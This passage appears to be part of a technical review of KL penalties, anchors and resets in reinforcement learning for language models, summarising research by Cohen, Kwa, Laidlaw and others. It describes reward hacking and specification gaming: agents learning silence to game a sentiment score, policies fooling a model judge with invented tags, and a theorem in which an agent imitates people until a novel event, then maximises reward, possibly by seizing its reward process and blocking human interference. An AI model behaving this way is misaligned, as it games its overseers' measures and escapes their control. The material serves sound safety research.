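Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first message of a new kind. By the theorem, once E occurs, some policy comes as close as desired to the highest achievable expected reward while diverging little from β. The proof constructs this policy as follows.

1. Take any program that predicts human behavior. Write a longer program that makes the same predictions until E occurs and afterwards predicts that the person will act to maximize the reward.
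2. The additional code has to recognize E, compute the reward and search for a good plan. It also needs a number that tells the search when to stop. Let Δ be its total length in bits.
3. The longer program's initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Until E occurs, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change this ratio.
4. When E occurs, programs of the longer kind therefore hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. So β gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it.

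The log-ratio between the two policies is thus at most Δ · log 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser but still valid bound.) This limit applies to the whole remaining lifetime, however long. Switching to reward maximization adds to the log-ratio only once, because afterwards the imitation itself predicts that the agent will continue. An agent with a lifetime limit on divergence can imitate people until a suitable event occurs, leaving the limit unused, and then switch.

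Whether a budget is large enough depends on Δ. Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part of the code as small, consisting of a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But even 100 bytes of code is 800 bits, or about 555 nats, so the theorem does not show that a lifetime budget of 20 nats is unsafe. A lifetime budget of 0.30 nats per step would reach 555 nats after about 1,850 steps.

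The theorem is about reward and does not by itself show that the agent would cause harm. That conclusion also requires assuming that only an unsafe strategy can keep the reward near its maximum permanently, which Cohen and colleagues consider fairly plausible. For example, the agent might take control of the process that sets its reward and stop people from interfering. The agent would also have to be capable enough to find such a strategy.

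### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of human data does not appear in the bound. More data can only make E harder to describe, because the simplest events will already have happened. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in a baby's second month with the simplest in an adult's last month. The adult's event takes only slightly longer to describe.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the fact that each time step is reached only once, and some enormous step numbers have very short descriptions. For example, after a billion steps, step 10¹⁰⁰ is still in the future but takes only a few symbols to write. The safe budget therefore hardly grows as the data accumulate. As a practical parallel, they note that developers of self-driving cars keep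 meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse than limiting KL divergence. Total variation distance measures how much probability the agent moves, regardless of how unlikely the action was under the anchor. Even if the anchor imitates humans perfectly, an agent under this limit raises the probability only of actions that maximize the reward. Under a KL limit, an action to which the anchor gives zero probability remains impossible.

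### The silent teacher

Solomonoff induction is not computable, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument with a language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which has no preference training. In a simulated chat, the agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. Mixtral also served as the anchor, with the penalty KL(π‖β). Each chat lasted 256 tokens.

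The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per nat of divergence from the imitation, as in ordinary preference training. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so large that the agent learned nothing. They then built a network that cannot exceed a set limit on total divergence over the whole chat, and trained agents with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

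The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and two silent speakers can exchange many replies in 256 tokens. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish the silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing it used little of the remaining budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent did not have enough to change the spacing and was only moderately successful at keeping the chat silent.

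The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimized policy in each pair.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral over the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats allows behavior that the anchor would produce about once in 22,000 chats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you," though they did not measure this. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the anchor, its model of people.

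When the researchers doubled the length of the chat and kept the total budget fixed, the divergence per token halved, but silence remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Behavior can therefore change a lot even when the divergence per token is small. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence, which starts again from zero if they update the anchor.

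The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little divergence from an imitation, steer it into simple behavior that people rarely show. It does not confirm that the best-rewarded behavior is generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the model and the training were too weak to produce the failure in the theorem, and they call the outcome bad but not catastrophic. The test used one task and a few training runs, and they discarded one 10-nat run because its agent had learned too little. The simulated student also wrote with very little randomness, which may have made it easier to lock into a pattern than a person would be.

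### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Even a perfect model of people would not remove errors in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. They show that the outcome depends on how often the anchor's behavior produces extreme values of X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails.

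If the reward is heavy-tailed, an agent can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence from the anchor. It does this by behaving like the anchor almost all the time and very rarely producing something with an enormous reward. Suppose the anchor's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1. The table shows how much the agent must diverge from the anchor to get rewards above a given threshold more often.

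| Threshold | Anchor's frequency above it | Agent's frequency above it | Gain in average proxy reward | KL from the anchor, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | About 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | About 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1,500 | 0.00005 |

In the last row, the agent gains a hundred times as much as in the first row with a much smaller divergence. If the rewards instead exceed t with probability e^(−t), moving 1 percent of the probability above 1,000 adds about 10 to the average reward but requires a divergence of about 10 nats, and a higher threshold does not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain. The limit on gains in preference training, s · √(2K) for K nats, depended on normally distributed rewards and does not hold for heavy-tailed ones. The formula for the optimal policy also fails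 for heavy-tailed rewards, because its divisor Z is infinite for every λ.

If true utility is light-tailed, such a policy changes the agent's behavior so little that average true utility ends up no higher than the anchor's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The name is somewhat misleading, because the theorem predicts that optimization brings no improvement, not that it causes a disaster.

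If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the utility has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues found a similar contrast between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors, under somewhat stronger conditions, when they selected only outputs whose reward exceeds a rising threshold. A quantilizer does this as q shrinks. The quantilizer's limit on harm would still hold, but with heavy-tailed errors its true utility would fall back to the anchor's average, because an extreme score would nearly always come from an extreme error.

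Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that would get exceptional scores from Starling. An agent that used the best of these sequences 1 percent of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

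These tests suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is unlikely for those two models, but they don't show that a KL penalty makes such models safe. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. More importantly, the reassuring theorem assumes that errors are independent of true utility. Gao and colleagues saw true utility fall with reward models that were probably light-tailed too, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because the errors depended on true utility. In one of their examples, the reward has errors only for outputs of ordinary quality, with utility between −1 and 1. Selecting for higher and higher scores then yields outputs of ordinary quality, even though the errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality.

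Flawed rewards still cause problems in newer models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that reasoning training made models exploit flaws in their evaluation 32 to 170 percent more often. This is the effect of reasoning training as a whole, so it does not show how much a stronger anchor would have helped.

### An imitator that asks for help

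Cohen and colleagues propose closing the gap between people and their imitation by making the imitation pessimistic. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed such an imitator to act on its own. It keeps a set of the most credible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5, the imitator uses 0.5 and 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

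A parameter α determines how many models stay in the set. If α is smaller than δ times the initial weight of the correct model, the correct model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the imitation's probability β(a) for any action is at most the human probability τ(a), so the agent's divergence from the imitation, KL(π‖β), is at least as large as its divergence from people, KL(π‖τ). A budget on the first therefore also limits the second. If people would never do something, the imitation gives it zero probability, and an agent with a finite budget cannot do it either.

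The drawback is that humans must keep supervising the imitator, although the probability that it asks for help falls over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes over an infinite lifetime is finite. In a small simulation, the imitator sent restaurant requests for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and a client would quit once the choices clearly failed to match their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times, or on roughly 4 percent of the requests, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The imitator considered about half a million simple models, one of which was correct.

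In 2024, nobody knew how to build a practical version of this method for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several networks could stand in for the set of credible models, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same possibility. They also expect any anchor of this kind to limit how far an agent can surpass people. The anchor would also be only as good as the trusted people it imitates. If people cause an event one time in a million, an agent with a budget of 10 nats could still raise its probability to 76 percent.

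### Penalties on visited states

Small changes in an agent's actions can add up to a large change in the outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example with simulated diabetes patients. The proxy reward included the cost of insulin, and an agent that gave slightly less insulin than the anchor at each step drove the patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The paper also proves that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

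They instead penalize differences in the occupancy measure μ, which records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Their distance is the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(μ_π‖μ_β) = average of μ_π/μ_β over the agent's visits, minus 1.

It grows with the ratio itself, whereas KL grows with the ratio's logarithm. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the anchor's behavior. Measured in standard deviations under the anchor, the agent's gain in true reward is then at least

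(1/r) · [ gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ].

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and χ² = 4, the true gain is at least 1. If χ² is 16 instead, the lower bound is −0.5, so the true reward might have fallen.

The researchers tested the method on tasks with flawed rewards. In the traffic task, the agent controlled a few cars among simulated human drivers. Its anchor was a standard model of human driving, and its proxy reward was average speed. Without an anchor, the cars learned to block a highway on-ramp so that highway traffic could move freely. The language task used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table shows median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with traffic and glucose values in thousands.

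| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 9.2 |
| Anchor alone | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as on actions |
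| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred when the proxy was optimized without one. In glucose control and pandemic policy, however, only the penalty on visits, not the penalties on actions, meaningfully improved on the anchor. For a chatbot that writes one answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the answer determines everything the policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once language models train on long conversations or use tools.

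The occupancy measure has no simple formula, so the designer must train a second network to distinguish the agent's visits from the anchor's and keep updating it as the agent learns. The table also reports each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which designers normally can't see. The formula for the strength depends on r, which is also unknown unless someone can measure the true reward on a sample of the anchor's behavior.

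### What a chi-squared penalty adds

A limit on chi-squared divergence restricts how much an agent can raise the probability of a rare event more tightly than a KL budget does, but less tightly than a quantilizer. The quantilizer with q = 1/22,026 has a chi-squared divergence of at most 22,025. An agent allowed that much divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 15 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for the quantilizer and 76 percent for an agent with a KL budget of 10 nats.

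A chi-squared penalty also prevents heavy-tailed rewards from yielding large gains for little divergence, as long as the rewards have a finite variance. The gain in average reward cannot exceed the standard deviation of reward under the anchor times √χ², so an enormous gain requires an enormous chi-squared divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, the agent with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. Penalizing divergence in the situations the agent visits would not be enough by itself, since Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty has the same weakness there.

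Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, adapt the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO). They argue that a KL penalty is too weak where the data contain few comparisons, because the learned reward can be badly wrong there. Their method changes one function in DPO's loss to apply a mixture of chi-squared and KL penalties.

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to match a given policy π* then depends on how well the data cover that policy, measured by the average of π*/β over the policy's answers. Methods without such protection may need data that cover every policy the model could learn. The result is also guaranteed never to be much worse than the anchor. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a single score. They also prove that the same guarantee is impossible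 for general preferences, which can include cycles where people favor A over B, B over C and C over A.

A chi-squared penalty still measures distance from the imitation, not from people. If people never take an action and the imitation gives it a probability of 1 percent, an agent with a chi-squared limit of 99 can take it every time. The switch to reward maximization in Cohen and colleagues' theorem also remains possible, although its penalty can now be as high as about 2^Δ instead of 0.69 · Δ.

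### Bounded rewards

The simplest protection against heavy tails is to limit the reward, since a bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed. Researchers who train agents on Atari games commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping discards information that may matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. A clipped reward would penalize the agent no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

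The limit on reward also has to apply to each outcome. If the designers instead average unlimited rewards and then apply a bounded function to the average, an agent with heavy-tailed rewards can bring that function close to its maximum through rare extreme scores. The agent then does best by reducing its divergence from the anchor to almost zero, which leaves true utility near the anchor's level.

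Bounded rewards do not narrow the gap between people and their imitation. Cohen and colleagues' theorem already assumes that total utility lies between 0 and 1. Their agent can depart from human behavior without an enormous score if the situation is new enough that the imitation still assigns some probability to the agent's next actions.

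## Language-model training that removes, resets or updates the anchor, from 2024

Guarantees based on closeness to people require a fixed anchor that models people. Since 2024, many developers of language models have stopped using one. Some train without a KL penalty. Others keep the penalty but periodically replace the anchor with a recent copy of the policy, so the anchor moves away from human text. They do this for performance and stability, and the case for it is strongest when a program can check the model's answers.

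### Rewards from checkable answers

In preference training, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the learned reward model is accurate. A program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution is just as accurate on text that the anchor would never generate. With such a program, the penalty still slows learning and requires running the anchor on every generated text to obtain its probabilities.

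Many reasoning models train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or one of its variants. For each problem, the policy writes a group of answers, and the program scores each one. An answer with reward R has the advantage

A = (R − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set ratio, such as 20 percent, before the policy writes new answers. Over many steps, these changes can still add up to a large distance from the anchor, which the original GRPO limits with a KL penalty.

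DAPO, a variant from 2025, drops the penalty. According to *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), its developers and several other teams argued that a model naturally diverges from its starting point as it learns to reason at length. DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster, and skips problems that the policy always solves or always fails, since every advantage is then zero.

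Ackermann and colleagues list large open models from 2025 whose developers removed the penalty, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, and others whose developers kept it, including Kimi K2.

### The penalty with a reliable and an unreliable checker

Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with two kinds of reward. One came from fixed rules that compared the model's answer with the solution. The other came from the language-model judge described earlier, which is given the solution but can be fooled. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each policy solved. The last row gives the results for the penalty on gradient length that the researchers proposed to replace the KL penalty.

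| Training | 0.5B, rules | 1.5B, rules | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rules, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made little difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability without a penalty and improved with one. The argument for removing the penalty therefore depends on how reliable the reward is, and the reward can be unreliable even when a task has known answers. The researchers used a λ of 0.05 from their preference training and did not tune it for these tests, so a weaker penalty might have lowered the smaller model's score less.

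Fixed scoring rules can also be a flawed proxy. The rules in this experiment gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for its format, and without a KL penalty the smaller model learned the format at the expense of accuracy. The researchers also trained the larger model without a penalty on MATH, a harder set of problems, which they grouped by how often the model had solved similar ones before training. In the hardest group, accuracy rose from 11.7 to 15.2 percent in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3 percent by step 1,000. In the easiest group, it kept rising, from 83.0 to 87.9 percent. They did not test a KL penalty on MATH, so it is unclear whether one would have prevented the decline.

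### A small penalty for long training runs

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA kept the penalty. They think the case for removing it applies mainly to raw models that have not yet learned to write out their reasoning. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned this from the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They trained it using GRPO, modified with DAPO's changes, on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following, for roughly 16,000 GPU-hours.

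Liu and colleagues were mainly concerned about entropy collapse, in which the policy becomes nearly deterministic early in training. GRPO then gets little training signal because all the answers in a group are alike. In a comparison of training runs, entropy fell sharply under plain GRPO without a KL penalty. A KL penalty with λ = 0.0001, DAPO's higher clipping limit and an adjustable bonus for randomness each reduced the problem. They combined the penalty with the higher clipping limit. The comparison does not show that the penalty was still necessary once the clipping limit was higher, or that it improved the final scores.

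This penalty is very weak. If a correct answer earns 1, a divergence of 1,000 nats subtracts only 0.1 from the reward before GRPO rescales the rewards. InstructGPT's λ was 200 times as large. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that the KL term could come to dominate training as the policy moved away from a fixed anchor, leaving little room for further improvement.

Their solution was to reset the anchor to a recent copy of the policy when scores stalled or fell, and to restart the optimizer, which stores information about past gradients. When they extended the first of their eight runs without a reset, scores on programming problems dropped sharply. The second run began with a reset and kept the same settings, and scores rose again. This is some evidence that resets help, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new anchor and how much from restarting the optimizer. Later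 resets often came with other changes, such as new training data or larger groups of answers.

The final model scored about 15 points higher than the original model in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put the answer between the required tags, which the original model had failed to do even on easy problems.

### What resets do to the optimum

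Resets weaken the penalty, even if λ never changes. As in repeated preference training with the same reward, each round multiplies the previous optimum by exp(r(a)/λ) and rescales. After n rounds from an anchor τ, the result is

πₙ(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( n · r(a)/λ ),

which is the optimum of a single round with a penalty strength of λ/n. In the first section's example, people choose three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The table shows what repeated rounds with λ = 1 do.

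| Rounds | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | KL from the latest anchor | KL from the human anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.18 |

In the fifth round, the measured divergence is only 0.01 nats, yet the policy almost always takes the action that people take least. Adding up the rounds' divergences also understates the policy's divergence from people, which is 1.06 nats after two rounds, while the sum is 0.54. By the fifth round, the penalty still discourages sudden changes, but its anchor is no longer a model of people, so any guarantee based on closeness to people has to use the last column.

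The equivalence is exact only for KL(π‖τ) and only if each round converges. The usual GRPO code, like that of Liu and colleagues, in effect penalizes KL(τ‖π) instead. With that penalty, the two procedures are similar but not identical. Two rounds at λ = 1 give the best action a probability of 0.746, and one round at λ = 0.5 gives it 0.715.

### Updating the anchor in DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also compares the policy with an anchor, so it can use a moving one too. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tried two kinds of update. A hard update copies the policy into the anchor every T steps. A soft update changes the anchor's parameters at every step to

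α · (policy's parameters) + (1 − α) · (anchor's parameters).

They call both versions "trust region" methods, after optimization methods that search only near the current solution.

They were motivated by a side effect of DPO. Training is meant to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, but it often lowers the probability of both, and the lost probability goes to answers outside the data. They suspect that this is hard to reverse once the policy is far from the anchor, because the loss surface is then nearly flat. Resetting the anchor to the current policy removes the difference between the two and restores the curvature. In a small artificial task, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, and both kinds of update reduced this.

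They then trained Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. They applied the updates to DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two answers' log-ratios instead of widening it indefinitely, and KTO weighs losses more heavily than gains. GPT-4 compared the resulting models' answers with those from the same method using a fixed anchor. Hard updates with T = 512 won more comparisons than they lost in 15 of the 18 combinations of task, method and model size, while soft updates with α = 0.6 did so in 10.

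The soft updates may have done worse because they changed the anchor faster than the hard updates did. With α = 0.6, the original anchor's share of the parameters falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about one part in 10,000, after ten steps, and the anchor is then almost identical to the current policy. A hard update with T = 512, by contrast, keeps each anchor for hundreds of steps.

Both kinds of update did well with Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, with α = 0.8 and T = 32. Hard updates raised the length-corrected win rate from 18.2 to 27.7 percent for DPO, from 14.4 to 28.1 for IPO and from 14.2 to 16.5 for KTO. The fixed-anchor scores came from an earlier paper whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues copied, so small differences in training could account for some of the gain.

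Models trained with an updated anchor moved further from the original policy than fixed-anchor models did, but the divergence harmed them less. On 150 provocative prompts, GPT-4 rated the two about equally at small divergences from the original, but rated the updated-anchor models higher when both had the same large divergence. Lowering λ with a fixed anchor did not achieve the same result.

### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

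If resets only weakened the penalty, a smaller λ from the start should work equally well. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. As in Gao's experiments, they used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained the policies on a smaller reward model, which had learned from the large model's choices. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the large model preferred a policy's summary to the reference summary.

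| Model | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | DPO with anchor updates | GRPO, fixed anchor | GRPO, anchor resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets produced large gains for three of the four models under GRPO, but almost no gains under DPO. For the smallest Pythia model, the researchers also kept the anchor fixed and tried values of λ from 0.03 to 0.08, but none did as well as combining a stronger penalty with resets every 200 steps. They then kept the original anchor and divided λ by i in round i, which gives the same optimum as resetting in every round. This schedule beat a constant λ but not the resets.

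One comparison used λ = 0.06 without resets and λ = 0.3 with them. By the formula, five rounds at 0.3 have the same optimum as one round at 0.06, and the smaller reward model's scores were similar at that point. The large model's scores, however, were much higher with resets. Two training procedures can evidently find answers that score equally well on a proxy but differ in true utility, and the formula does not capture that difference.

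The researchers attribute the difference to the path of training. At the start of each round, reward rises quickly and the policy's gradient grows. After the reward levels off, continued training shrinks the gradient and moves the policy to a flatter region, where small changes to it barely affect its reward. The smaller reward model also agreed better with the large one on answers from such policies. A reset starts the next round from this region, and the new anchor keeps the policy near it, while a schedule still pulls the policy toward the original model. Longer rounds worked better, as this explanation predicts, but required more computation. The researchers speculate that resets help DPO less because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to exploit.

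The advantage did not carry over to a test with general instructions, judged by GPT-4.1-nano. With the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, resets won 17.4 percent of comparisons, against 16.9 percent for a fixed anchor. The fixed anchor did better at 1.5 billion parameters (27.6 percent to 27.1) and at 3 billion (52.8 percent to 49.2). The smallest and largest models trained for at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at the usual interval. These results suggest that resets can do more than weaken the penalty, but are not reliably better than a well-tuned fixed anchor.

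A 2023 method called elastic resets resets the policy instead of the anchor. It keeps a running average of the policy's parameters, periodically returns the policy to that average, and restarts the average from the original model. This pulls the policy back toward the original model, whereas an anchor reset replaces that model as the anchor.

### Errors that pass into the next anchor

A new anchor also contains whatever the policy has learned wrongly. Suppose the reward in round k is r + eₖ, where eₖ is an error. After n rounds, the optimum is proportional to

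τ(a) · exp( [n · r(a) + e₁(a) + … + eₙ(a)] / λ ).

Over n rounds, reward errors that vary randomly from round to round partly cancel, so their sum grows only with √n, while the true reward's contribution grows with n. An error that recurs in every round, such as a preference for long answers, also grows with n.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) studied this in iterative DPO, where each round's policy writes new answers and then serves as the next round's anchor. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for three rounds on requests for help. A larger reward model chose the better of the new answers, and the researchers randomly reversed a fixed share of its choices. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the policy's answers to those the model gave before preference training.

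| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with merged anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

Every round improved the policy when the labels were clean, but with 10 or 30 percent of labels reversed, the third round undid part of the second round's gain. The bottom rows, with 50 and 70 percent reversed, are weaker evidence of accumulating errors. Labels that are half wrong contain no information about preferences, and a policy that correctly learns from labels that are 70 percent wrong should get steadily worse.

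To remedy this, Fu and Xue build each anchor from a weighted average of the parameters of several earlier policies, not just the latest. They train the averaging weights to favor preferred answers over rejected ones, with an additional term that keeps the weights from concentrating on one policy. At 10 percent noise, the third-round win rate was 68.4 percent with that term and 63.0 percent without it. Simple averaging reached 63.7 percent.

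Merging acts as a partial reset to the extent that averaging parameters also averages log-probabilities. An equal mixture of the original model and the optima of the first two rounds would then be equivalent to an anchor from round one instead of round two, which would slow the buildup of recurring errors. But merging helped by 6.9 points even with clean labels, so it must do more than protect against noisy labels.

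*Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2024) combines separately trained models into one anchor by taking the harmonic mean of their probabilities, which stays close to the lowest one. If two equally weighted models give an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, the anchor gives it about 0.02 before rescaling. As with the pessimistic imitator in the previous section, the penalty for an answer is small only if all the models give it a fairly high probability. Le and colleagues report better predictions of human preferences than with a single anchor, especially when training data were scarce, but they did not design the method to guarantee safety.

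### Ignoring the anchor where it disagrees with people

Some variants of DPO have no anchor and just widen the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between these variants and DPO. Let m be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. DPO trains on the difference between the policy's m and the anchor's, and the training signal weakens as this difference grows.

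Suppose the anchor makes the rejected answer about 20 times as likely as the preferred one, so its m is −3, and training has brought the policy's m to −1. The policy still favors the rejected answer by 2.7 to 1, but its m is 2 higher than the anchor's, so with λ = 1 the pair's weight in training falls to 0.12, from a maximum of 1. The new method, HyPO, replaces the anchor's m with zero whenever it is negative, which raises the weight here to 0.73. With λ = 0.1, the same weights result when the values of m are ten times as large, which can easily happen with long answers.

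Yuan and colleagues found that even an anchor that had already learned from preferences gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one in about 45 percent of pairs. They report that HyPO achieved an average relative improvement of 41.2 percent over DPO on tests of general instruction following. But HyPO's anchor can no longer be interpreted as a prior, because a strong prior for one answer should outweigh a slight human preference for the other.

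### Readable reasoning without an anchor

A reward that checks only the final answer does not favor clear reasoning over gibberish that leads to the same result. Adding a penalty on KL(π‖τ) favors clear reasoning, at least in principle, because the optimal policy then keeps the anchor's odds between texts with correct answers, which all receive the same reward. If the anchor reaches correct answers in plain English a thousand times as often as in a private shorthand, so does the optimal policy, for any λ above zero. Without the penalty, the two are equally good, and the course of training determines which one the policy uses.

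A very weak penalty does little to prevent shorthand if shorthand improves accuracy. At λ = 0.0001, the gain from a style that solves 1 percent more problems outweighs the penalty as long as the style adds less than 100 nats of divergence.

Experiments offer only indirect evidence of how much readability a KL penalty preserves. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy against the language-model judge without a penalty, it filled its answers with brackets and invented tags that misled the judge. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this. Liu and colleagues used a penalty, but during their third run the policy began repeating its answers and failing to stop. They corrected this by penalizing unfinished answers rather than strengthening the anchor. Neither team had people rate the reasoning, which would have measured readability directly.

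Developers can also reward a readable format directly. In the MATH experiment, the policy earned up to one point for numbered lists, bullet points, step headings and words such as "First" and "Finally", compared with two points for a correct answer. A policy can earn the formatting point with text that looks orderly but makes no sense.
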